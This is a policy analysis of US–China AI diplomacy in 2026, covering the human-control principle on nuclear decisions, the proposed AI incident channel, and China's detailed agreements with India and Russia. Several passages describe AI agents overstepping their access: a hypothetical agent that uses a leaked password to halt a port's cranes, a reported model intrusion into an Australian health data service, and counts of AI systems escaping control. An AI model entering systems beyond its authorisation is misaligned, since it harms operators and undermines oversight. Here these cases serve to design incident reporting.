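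Trump's exact wording is uncertain. BigGo Finance converts its dollar figures into yen, which suggests that it worked from a Japanese report, so his words may have been translated into Japanese and back into English. Reuters confirms that he spoke to NBC after the summit. It also confirms the substance, reporting that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Xinhua does not attribute any such phrase to Xi.

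"Minimum guardrails" is therefore best read as Trump's description of a conversation, not the name of an agreement. He was similarly vague after the Beijing summit in May. When reporters asked what kind of guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026).

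Trump does not mention weapons in the remarks about AI that BigGo Finance quotes. Bessent's account a day later was much more definite than Trump's.

### Washington asks for a principle

Both times, American officials presented the general statement on human control as an achievement. The common description of the two sides would instead lead us to expect Beijing to press for such a statement and Washington to ask how anyone would check it. When asked in Lima for more detail on the agreement, Sullivan gave an argument that a Chinese diplomat could also have used to defend a no-first-use treaty, saying that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there".

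He thought the principle was worth having because of a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. His reasoning is close to the Chinese argument that working-level cooperation needs confidence at the top first.

The simplest explanation is that the United States gave up very little by accepting this principle. Unlike a no-first-use pledge, a promise that a human will make the decision allows the United States to keep threatening to use nuclear weapons first. It also does not restrict surveillance flights or arms sales. As with the 1998 promise on targeting, American officials did not insist on verifying a commitment whose terms suited them.

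Time was probably also a factor, since a leader can announce a principle on the day he agrees to it. Biden had two months left in office and could not have completed a long negotiation over warning systems. Trump arrived in Shenzhen just after his party had lost control of Congress, and analysts told Reuters that he was hoping to strengthen his standing.

On the day of the 2026 Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The principle of human involvement in military decisions also suited his opposition to rules for companies, because it restrains armies, at least formally, and places no obligations on the companies that build the models.

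Beijing's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the usual description. If Beijing valued agreed principles above all, it would presumably have published the wider principle Bessent described. But it had good reason not to if it had never agreed to that principle, or if it thought the wording might restrict its own forces.

### A useful norm or a record of existing practice

Sceptics can point out that the Lima sentence had no visible effect. Brookings found that each government already considered this restraint wise, and Sullivan saw no imminent risk. Few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. If both countries would have behaved the same way without the promise, it only recorded existing policy.

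But a promise that requires little of a leader at first can become harder to keep later. Suppose that in ten years faster missiles cut a president's warning time from 20 minutes to five, and a general proposes letting software order the retaliation. An official who opposes the plan could cite the head of state's public commitment. That might not win the argument, and outsiders might never hear of it, but it would strengthen the official's case. On this view, the best time to agree on human control is before either military wants to give it up.

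General texts sometimes change what governments and companies do. Geopolitechs suggested that AI governance might start in the same way as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding document that the United Nations adopted unanimously. Many countries have since written its core principles into law, and multinational companies have put them into their policies and supply contracts. But the sentence from Lima gives officials no task comparable to those in the Guiding Principles, which made states responsible for protecting human rights and companies responsible for respecting them, and called for remedies for victims.

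The idea has survived a change of government in Washington. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that Trump would keep to anything Biden and Xi had discussed. Two years later Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, was claiming credit for a wider version of the same principle and insisting that competition over AI would not affect it. That is some evidence that a norm is taking hold, although Bessent may have found the idea as easy to support as Biden's officials had.

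There is less evidence that the sentence became a basis for further talks. Sullivan called it a foundation for work on both AI safety and nuclear risk, but said that further steps would depend on China and that he was not predicting any. The two governments held no official AI dialogue in the following 18 months, and they never publicly settled whether the promise covered early warning or what human control meant.

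The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on the day of the Shenzhen meeting was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence. The United States and China had already accepted that sentence, and including it would have added Russia's acceptance. According to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the text covered reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. It repeated the 1985 sentence on nuclear war, which Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed, but he told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

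## The AI incident channel and the details it lacks

Unlike the presidents' understanding on human control, which is a principle with no practical measure behind it, the incident channel is the kind of practical measure Americans usually want. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set it up, but they announced it in a single sentence that didn't say who would run it or when it should be used. The AI talks that produced it began with a summit in Beijing four months earlier, where the most prominent result was a phrase about the whole relationship.

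### A Chinese phrase in an American fact sheet

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House announced in a fact sheet dated 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

The phrase came from Xi. The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw its use in an American document as a sign that the administration was adopting Xi's way of describing the relationship. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two readouts and concludes that the governments meant different things by the phrase. In her account, Washington got deals it could advertise, while Beijing got a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

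The two sides have not settled on the wording either. The Chinese list of outcomes from September describes a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The American sentence from May omits "respect", the word Beijing could most easily cite against an arms sale to Taiwan. In November Bessent told a New York audience that he wanted a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In trade talks, "balance" usually refers to the American deficit, though Bessent also spoke of mutual respect elsewhere in the speech.

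This fits Pye's account of the principles-first habit fairly well. The Americans quickly accepted a general phrase, and the Chinese side then built on it. Six months later in Shenzhen, Xi called for concrete action to carry out the leaders' consensus, according to Xinhua, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

At the same Beijing summit, the leaders agreed to hold official talks on AI. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much to expect from the new channels. One of them, the sociologist Junmin Wang, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The summit produced both the phrase and the AI talks, so it is hard to tell whether Beijing would have refused the talks without the phrase.

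### One Sunday in New York

In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the talks would probably happen before Xi's visit to Washington. They took place on 20 September, three days before the visit began, as part of a round of trade consultations.

He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters, according to a commentary on a Chinese business website (Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, 2026). They discussed creating a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Bessent said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). The Chinese side called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese,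 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

The most direct explanation for the missing details is that the negotiators ran short of time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, quotes someone involved on the Chinese negotiating side as saying that time had been very tight, so the two countries planned to deal with specific issues at the next session, in November. This account is plausible because the officials also had tariffs to discuss that Sunday and their leaders were due to announce results within the week, though an unnamed official has good reason to blame a lack of time rather than a disagreement.

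Trump's views may have mattered too. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He could announce a line of communication without imposing any duty on an American company.

Huxiu suggests another cause. On 18 September CNN reported that an American military analyst had used a chatbot in the spring to assess a cargo ship in the Middle East, and that the chatbot had wrongly concluded the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Huxiu describes the ship as Chinese and notes that the New York talks began two days after the story appeared.

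But the governments had been planning September talks on AI since at least July, and Huxiu concedes that neither has linked the channel to the ship. The story may have made the subject more urgent without putting it on the agenda. The idea was also circulating in the industry. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, says in the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's report *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that people had discussed something like the Cold War "red telephone".

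### Two texts, line by line

On the afternoon of Friday 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. The White House published the US results late that night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese results on Saturday in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

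The table lists the main differences. The American wording on AI comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and the trade items come from ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term both leaders agreed to use | "AI", with no agreement on terms |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
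| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| American coal | China to import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and 2028 | Not listed |
| Rare earths | Work towards returning shipments to "appropriate levels" | Not listed |

The Chinese list opens with the phrase about strategic stability. AI comes seventh, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The American fact sheet has more about purchases and supplies, a pattern Liu had also found in the May readouts.

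The two sentences describe the channel in the same words except for the name of the technology. Neither contains the word "serious", which Bessent used when he described the channel in November, so read literally, the agreement covers every incident involving AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

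The disagreement over names could cause confusion once the channel is in use. CCTV reported that Trump signed an order on 29 September under which the US government uses "super intelligence" and no longer recognises the term "artificial intelligence". A Chinese officer who receives a message about an "SI incident" might wonder whether it means a powerful new model or any faulty chatbot. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on a one-sentence definition.

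### An accident at a port

An example shows why the missing details matter. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that collects shipping schedules. On a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday morning in China, the agent reaches the login page of a port in Ningbo. It finds an old password in a public file, enters the network and changes a setting, which stops the port's cranes for 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt. The port's engineers trace the connection to an American data centre. A day later, the company notices what its agent did.

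The American side first has to decide whether to report it. If the threshold is serious damage, 40 minutes of idle cranes may not meet it, which would leave the Chinese side to guess what happened. A threshold of any unauthorised access would cover this case, but also many trivial ones. Huxiu cites a British institute that recorded 306 cases worldwide of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. If one in ten had reached a computer in the other country, the line would have carried about one report a day, and its staff might have stopped treating reports as urgent.

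A narrower rule could cover any unauthorised access to systems such as ports, power grids and hospitals. It would not cover the cargo ship incident, in which people nearly acted on the chatbot's wrong answer but the chatbot did not break into any system. The governments would have to decide whether an AI incident includes a human mistake based on an AI system's output.

They would also have to decide who applies the rule. Huxiu reports a dispute over whether one side alone can judge that an incident threatens national security, but it gives no source. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control. The duty officer needs these definitions before sending the first message, though an American might hear the proposal as another Chinese request for principles.

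Next, someone has to know whom to contact. Bessent speaks for the American side on AI, but a company with a runaway agent would more likely call the FBI than the Treasury. In China, the port would probably report to the police or the internet regulator, but He Lifeng's trade team handles the talks with Washington. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking "the competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

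The content of the message matters as well. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government health data service during an internal exercise, an accident similar to the one in Ningbo. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. CCTV reported that the agent took internal files and tried to write to the server. Both accounts may be accurate, but each would give a minister a very different idea of how serious the event was. A fixed format could require the sender to list what the system read, what it changed and what the sender does not yet know.

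The Australian case also shows the limits of a reporting deadline. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. CCTV counts a delay of nearly three months, but much of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. A six-hour deadline starting at discovery would have brought the news forward by only 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August the company found out.

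In the Ningbo case, a deadline for governments would start only when the company told Washington. If the company's lawyers spent three weeks on the matter first, the US government could meet a six-hour deadline and still deliver the news 22 days after the accident. An international incident channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies look for such incidents and report them promptly.

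### Admissions and cover stories

The company's lawyers would have reasons to delay a report, since it might lead to sanctions, a lawsuit or a ban on the company's products in China. The governments could agree that a report is not an admission of fault and that neither will use it as grounds for punishment. Washington would find it hard to keep this promise in full, because the administration does not control Congress, the courts or the states. The administration could at least promise not to use its own powers this way.

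Beijing might also read the accident as an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, a technical event could look like a deliberate one. A message helps only as far as the other side believes it, and a government that had attacked the port would have every reason to call the attack an accident.

Suppose Chinese analysts think that, of 100 intrusions like this one, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. They expect Washington to report 16 of the accidents. If they think Washington would also pass off 8 of the attacks as accidents, they expect 24 messages, of which 16 are true. An intrusion that Washington reports as an accident is then twice as likely to be an accident as an attack. But if they think Washington would lie about 40 of the attacks, only 16 of 56 messages are true, so a message raises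 their estimate of the chance of an accident only slightly, from 20 to 29 per cent.

If the format required every report to include the password the agent used and the addresses it connected from, the port could lock the agent out. Chinese analysts would also have more reason to believe the report, because a spy who handed over this information would lose a way into the port, while a sender reporting a real accident would lose nothing. The sender could provide these details without revealing how the model works, which is what American companies most want to protect.

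Beijing would have to provide the same details when a Chinese model caused the accident. Yuyuan Tantian goes further than American officials have in public by asking what should happen to a side that fails to report. Without some consequence, the channel remains voluntary. But penalties might lead both governments to set a high threshold for reporting so that they would seldom be in breach.

### How earlier lines performed

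An AI incident channel helps only if someone answers it. The United States and China have had direct lines since 1998, when one opened between their presidents' offices. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

After the collision near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, could not reach the Chinese officers he knew. He was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and had met many of them. He first saw a Chinese diplomat that evening, about 12 hours after the collision. The presidents' line and the 1998 maritime agreement already existed, but neither led to a quick conversation.

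The two defence ministries agreed on their own link, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008, and the ministers first used it that April. One side asks for a call and the other decides whether to accept. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call. Its defence ministry said that by using force the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks between the militaries.

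The refusal did not cut all contact. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken to China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, the day before the shooting, and the two met in Munich two weeks after it. Beijing declined one particular conversation, openly enough for the refusal to serve as a protest.

Other calls went through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took that call and another in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol.

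The equipment worked well enough in all these cases, and who wanted to talk seems to have mattered more. Milley was offering reassurance that Beijing had reason to want. Austin wanted to discuss a balloon that had already embarrassed China, and in 1999 and 2001 Chinese leaders had probably not yet decided what to say. An official with little freedom to depart from instructions is safer not answering the phone. These are only a few cases, and outsiders know about them mainly from American officials.

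If the pattern holds, the AI channel should work better for some messages than for others. Beijing would probably accept an American report about an American accident, because it would get useful information without having to confess anything. An American question about a Chinese model that had broken into a hospital's computers in Ohio would be more like Austin's call. The governments could reduce this problem by letting the receiving office acknowledge a message within an hour and answer it later, since an acknowledgement would not require a decision by the leadership.

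Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing tends to negotiate channels after one crisis and leave them unused in the next, which is a reason to doubt an AI incident channel. Beijing also cancelled several series of regular military talks in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two presidents did not agree to restore them until November 2023. The 2015 hotline for cybercrime requests had a defined purpose, but it was part of a dialogue that a new US administration soon replaced.

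### The military memorandum

Below its eight numbered items, the Chinese list from September 2026 includes a promise by the two militaries to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on how to communicate in a crisis and how to prevent one. ABC News attributes this to China's foreign ministry and reports that the Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might make the new stability more durable.

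The US and Chinese militaries had already discussed crisis communications in October 2020, at their first working group meeting on the subject. A useful text would cover what the 2008 telephone link leaves open, especially whether a side may refuse a call and how soon it must reply.

The memorandum and the AI channel could easily overlap. If an AI-assisted report had sent American forces towards a Chinese ship, Beijing would have needed to reach American commanders within minutes, and a line between trade officials would have been the wrong one. Neither government has said publicly which line would carry a message about AI in a military operation, or whether staff on one line could pass messages to the other.

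### November, and then Miami

Accounts of the channel's progress conflict. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, a New York think tank, told CCTV in the weeks after the summit that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. Neither government has confirmed this. On 10 November Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Rudd may have heard about an interim contact between the trade teams.

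The dialogue session due in November is equally unclear. Caixin still described it as upcoming on the 24th, and no public report confirms that it took place that month. It may have happened without an announcement, or the governments may be counting the Shenzhen summit as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the outcome he reported afterwards was the understanding on military decisions, and Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

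Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng reports that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal and new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to it. The truce and the tariffs are therefore the most urgent topics for Miami. Neither government has publicly promised that the incident channel will be ready by then.

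The May summit also produced the Board of Trade. According to the White House, it began operating in September. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, with a working group on agriculture to follow. The two delegations can therefore turn a summit announcement into a functioning body within six months. But tariffs are familiar work for them, and counting soybean shipments doesn't require either side to reveal secrets. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI, and that both governments might prefer to start there.

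## When China signs details and the United States leads with principles

Chinese officials have agreed to precise terms on military matters as well as farm trade. They have signed agreements with India that limit the size of army exercises, and one with Russia that specifies what a missile-launch notice must contain. American officials spent much of 2023 and 2024 gathering support for general statements about AI. Such cases would be rare or trivial if the principles-first habit were a fixed national trait.

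### Army exercises in the Himalayas

China and India fought a border war in 1962 and have never agreed where their roughly 3,500-kilometre border runs. Each army patrols up to what it considers the Line of Actual Control, which separates the areas the two sides hold. In September 1993 the two governments signed their first agreement on keeping the peace along the line.

The text, available from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, looks very much like the work of Chinese negotiators. It invokes the Five Principles of peaceful coexistence and rules out the use of force. It commits both sides to reduce their troops to ceilings they would agree on later, and bars exercises above certain levels in certain zones without specifying either. But the rule that soldiers who crossed the line had to go back as soon as the other side cautioned them was ready for use.

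But India wrote the first draft. *Stabilizing the Border*, by former Indian foreign secretary Vijay Gokhale (2023), reports that the talks went quickly once the two sides got around their main disagreement by agreeing to respect the line without settling its location. A reader who did not know who drafted the agreement could easily take its structure as evidence of a Chinese habit.

The details came in a second agreement in 1996. Neither side may hold exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) near the line, and each must give notice of exercises involving more than about 5,000. Combat aircraft must stay ten kilometres from the line, and soldiers may not open fire within two kilometres of it. China agreed to these distances with a weaker neighbour, but its 2014 rules with the United States on encounters between ships and aircraft set no fixed distance.

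The two sides never completed the harder tasks. The 1996 text lists the weapons they would reduce, including tanks, large guns and missiles, but gives no numbers. India argued that equal cuts would leave it worse off, because Chinese troops on the flat Tibetan plateau could return to the line much faster than Indian troops could climb to it. Both governments accepted that they had to define "mutual and equal security" before cutting anything, but they could not agree on a definition. Gokhale finds no sign of serious talks about cuts after 1998. In this case an undefined principle did hold up a practical measure, but India had as much reason as China to want the definition first.

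They also exchanged maps of the middle section of the line but stopped at the western one, in 2002 according to the Indian news site The Wire and in 2003 according to Gokhale. The two armies therefore had precise rules about distances from a line that they drew in different places. A pilot could stay ten kilometres from the line on his own side's map and be directly above it on the other side's.

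### The guiding principles of 2005

On 11 April 2005, China and India signed two texts about their disputed border. One set out what patrols should do when they met and named places where officers could talk. The other contained the guiding principles for a border settlement, which were the first of three planned stages. The two countries had already agreed to limits on military exercises nine years earlier.

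The *Agreement on the Political Parameters and Guiding Principles*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires a single package settlement covering the whole border. The settlement must take account of each side's strategic interests and protect the "settled populations" there. Officials may mark the boundary only after the second stage, in which the two sides agree on a framework.

According to The Wire, these articles outline a swap in which China would keep Aksai Chin, a high plateau in the west that it values for strategic reasons, and India would keep Arunachal Pradesh, a populated state in the east. This is close to what Zartman and Berman meant by a formula, but it did not settle who would keep Tawang, a populated district in Arunachal Pradesh that China also claims. The article on settled populations seemed to protect India's hold on Tawang, but Beijing denied that it affected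 its claim.

Accounts differ on how close the two sides came to completing the second stage. According to The Wire, they had broadly agreed on a framework by about 2013, but China was unhappy about India's growing ties with the United States. The Hindu reported that Dai Bingguo, who had led the talks for China until that year, later said the two countries were standing at the gate to a settlement and India held the key. He wanted India to give way in the east. Kantha (2026), in *India-China Boundary Negotiations and the 'Early Harvest'*, blames China's unwillingness to negotiate within the 2005 text. Ashok Kantha was India's lead negotiator for that text, so he is not a neutral source. The two governments may have been able to sign the principles only because each could interpret them as supporting its own position on Tawang.

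China and India have also swapped positions on whether to settle their border as a whole or section by section. In the early 1980s China pressed for a package deal covering the whole border, while India wanted to discuss each section separately. Since 2017 China has proposed settling the short Sikkim section first, as an "early harvest", and India has mostly insisted on a package deal.

The two sides' interests explain why they changed places better than national negotiating style does. The Chinese foreign ministry argued in 2017 that an 1890 treaty had already fixed the Sikkim boundary, so a new agreement would only restate it. Kantha thinks China's real aim is to fix the point where China, India and Bhutan meet. China's version of that point would strengthen its claim to a ridge above the roughly 22-kilometre-wide corridor that joins India to its northeastern states. China would then have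 the section it wanted most and could keep its other claims as leverage.

*China-India Boundary*, from the Washington research institute ICAS, instead finds that China's territorial settlements have followed a "principles-based package approach" and that India's negotiator, Ajit Doval, preferred to work from the bottom up. But it advises Doval to seek an early deal on a substantial part of the border and leave the hardest points for later. Kantha calls such a deal an "agreement with holes" and considers it more dangerous for India than a deal on Sikkim alone.

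### After the clash of 2020

On the night of 15 June 2020, Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Galwan valley, in the western section of the border. *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (Chadha, 2024) counts twenty Indian and at least four Chinese dead, the first deaths on the border since 1975. Each government blamed the other for crossing the line. Detailed rules, new meeting points and a set of guiding principles had not prevented the fight, although the ban on firing near the line may have kept it from getting worse.

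India then made better relations depend on a Chinese withdrawal. China wanted to separate the border from the rest of the relationship, and could cite the first of the 2005 principles, that differences over the boundary should not affect relations as a whole. American officials have asked roughly the same of Beijing when it has suspended military talks over Taiwan. Whether negotiators link issues seems to depend less on their nationality than on which side has the grievance.

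Indian and Chinese local commanders met 21 times. Before each meeting, a group of senior Indian officials set the minimum and maximum that the Indian commander could negotiate. The Council on Geostrategy described Chinese negotiators similarly, so tight instructions are not unique to China. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrols at the last two disputed places, and in December India announced that the opposing troops had finished pulling back from each other.

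India and China have since changed their method. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ten points of consensus for the 24th Round of Talks* (2025), they agreed to set up an expert group to explore an "Early Harvest" on the boundary. They also agreed to discuss reducing tensions between their forces, "beginning with the principles and modalities thereof". The document therefore deals with the boundary step by step but starts with principles for the troops. Kantha found that the Chinese version doesn't mention an early harvest and refers only to sections where conditions are ripe. He believes China was sending different messages to different audiences.

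A year later, the *Eight Points of Outcomes and Consensus for the 25th Round of Talks* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, changed the phrase to "Early and Substantial Harvest". India had used that name for a counter-proposal, earlier rejected by China, that covered both Sikkim and the whole middle section. Together they make up about 765 kilometres, or just over a fifth of the border. But the new text does not specify any section, and the experts' first task is to agree on their own terms of reference. The text is much more definite about two extra military hotlines and two extra meeting places for commanders.

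Both governments still say they want a package. According to one readout quoted in Deccan Herald, the talks will proceed "step by step", starting with the easy matters. The two governments have not completed the second stage in two decades, and they are now preparing to settle part of the border without it.

### Missile notices for Russia

Russia, not China, sought the launch notification agreement of October 2009. China fired most of its long-range test missiles north or northeast, towards Russian territory. Alberque and colleagues cite an American record of an April 2008 conversation in which Vladimir Putin told George W. Bush that his foreign minister was working hard on a deal.

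The result is a detailed document:

- It covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres if either country fires them in the other's general direction, and all launches of space rockets.
- Each side gives notice between 24 hours and 30 days ahead, and the notice remains valid for 14 days.
- The notice gives the type of vehicle, the launch area, the date and the time. For a missile it also gives the expected impact area.
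- A second notice follows within 48 hours of the launch.
- Officials meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

The US–Soviet agreement of 1988 does not require the second notice. The 2009 agreement is looser in one respect, because after its first five years each side may withhold notice of two missile launches a year. China and Russia also keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. The two sides evidently value it enough to continue, since China's State Council (2020) announced that the defence ministers had extended the agreement for ten years.

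China and Russia had also agreed on rules for their armed forces in July 1994. Either country can declare a temporary danger zone at sea for missile tests or live firing, and the other must keep its ships and aircraft out. If one strays in, firing must stop until it leaves. The rules also prohibit lasers that could blind people and provide an emergency radio channel with code phrases. They were modeled on a 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

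Beijing refused to base an agreement with Washington on the US–Soviet rules for ships and aircraft, saying this would imply hostility between China and the United States. Yet it had accepted similar rules with Russia, even though Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their shared border in 1969. The rules with Russia came two months before the Chinese and Russian presidents' no-first-use declaration, and the launch notices came long after it.

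On troops, China and Russia did move from general terms to specific ones. In 1990 they signed loosely worded guidelines on reducing their border forces. After settling most of the border and rebuilding relations, they agreed in 1997 to limit troops and weapons within 100 kilometres of it. Gokhale concludes that trust made the cuts possible, rather than the cuts creating trust. That supports the Chinese argument for settling political relations before military details, although Gokhale reached it by asking why the same kind of promise had failed with India. He also points out that the land on both sides of the Russian border is similar, so neither army lost an advantage by moving back.

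### The South China Sea code

In November 2002, China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a declaration on their conduct in the South China Sea. Several ASEAN members had wanted a binding code. The parties promised self-restraint, including not settling people on empty islands and reefs, and listed voluntary measures such as giving notice of joint military exercises. The declaration does not define the waters it covers, because Vietnam wanted to include the Paracel Islands and China refused. The parties said they would work towards a code later.

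They took nine years to agree on a short set of guidelines for carrying out the declaration, and until 2018 to combine their proposals for a code into one draft. During that time, China turned reefs it already held into large artificial islands with runways. The promise about empty reefs did not clearly cover this, since Chinese personnel were already there. The declaration's general call for self-restraint covered it, although each government could judge its own restraint. American analysts also cite Xi's 2015 promise at the White House not to militarise these outposts, which Brookings describes as a common example of a broken Chinese pledge.

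Outside the talks with Washington, this is the clearest case of a Chinese preference for general terms. But China was the strongest party, and its position at sea improved during the talks. Salacuse's executives would have expected the strongest party to want a detailed contract, though a country whose advantage is growing may prefer not to lock in any terms.

Even in the South China Sea talks, Chinese negotiators could be precise when they wanted to limit other countries. In the 2018 draft code of conduct, China proposed that no party hold joint military exercises with a country from outside the region if another party objected after being notified. This would have given China a veto over Philippine exercises with the United States, so the Southeast Asian governments had good reason to prefer vaguer wording.

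In 2023 the foreign ministers set a target of finishing the code by 2026. In 2025 they still had to settle three questions they had left open in 2002: whether it would be legally binding, which waters it would cover and what self-restraint meant.

### Purchase targets in the Phase One deal

The Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020 after 18 months of rising tariffs, is at least as detailed as any agreement on accidents or hotlines that Washington signed with Moscow. It gave Chinese customs officials 20 working days to register American dairy plants after receiving an updated list, and it gave Beijing 30 working days after the deal took effect to publish a plan for protecting intellectual property. Most of the duties fell on China. In many places the United States only affirmed that its existing practice met the same standard.

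China's best-known promise was to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. The text divides this increase into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, calculated that China bought about $289 billion over the two years, less than 60 per cent of the roughly $502 billion it had promised, including the 2017 baseline. Repeating its 2017 purchases in both years would have brought the total to about $302 billion, so by this measure China bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic stopped most Chinese travel to the United States, and airlines were not taking Boeing's grounded 737 MAX, but the targets were also very high from the start.

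China did better on the procedures. In October 2020 the Trump administration reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade. The administration had good reason to praise its own deal two weeks before an election, but the report is plausible because officials can register a dairy plant more easily than they can control a country's total demand for aircraft.

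Chinese negotiators accepted detailed obligations and even numerical targets from Washington without first getting a statement about the whole relationship. They did so under heavy tariffs, much as they had agreed to the 2015 cyber deal under the threat of sanctions. China did not keep the purchase promise despite its detail, but the detail allowed anyone with the trade figures to see that. Nobody could judge compliance with a promise of self-restraint as confidently.

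### American and Chinese statements on AI

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and it revised the text that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration is non-binding, but some of its provisions are quite practical. Under these provisions, governments should have lawyers review new systems, test the systems for clearly defined uses and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

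The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but Washington removed this clause in November. "Informing" a decision could include early warning, which the Lima sentence does not clearly cover. The Americans had therefore written a stricter principle for a broad group of countries than the one they later agreed with Beijing.

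In March 2024 the United States led a resolution on civilian AI through the UN General Assembly, which adopted it without a vote. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China was among the co-sponsors. In July China led a resolution on a narrower subject, helping developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States supported it.

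China's other two texts are broader. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 starts from general aims, such as putting people first and respecting sovereignty. It also opposes blocking other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American chip controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, has more proposals for practical work.

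| Text | Led by | Subject | One of its more specific requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | Military AI | Be able to switch off systems that misbehave |
| Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | AI in general | Sort systems by risk and test them accordingly |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | United States | Civilian AI | Let users and outsiders report faults after release |
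| UN resolution, July 2024 | China | Developing countries' access to AI | Share knowledge and training |
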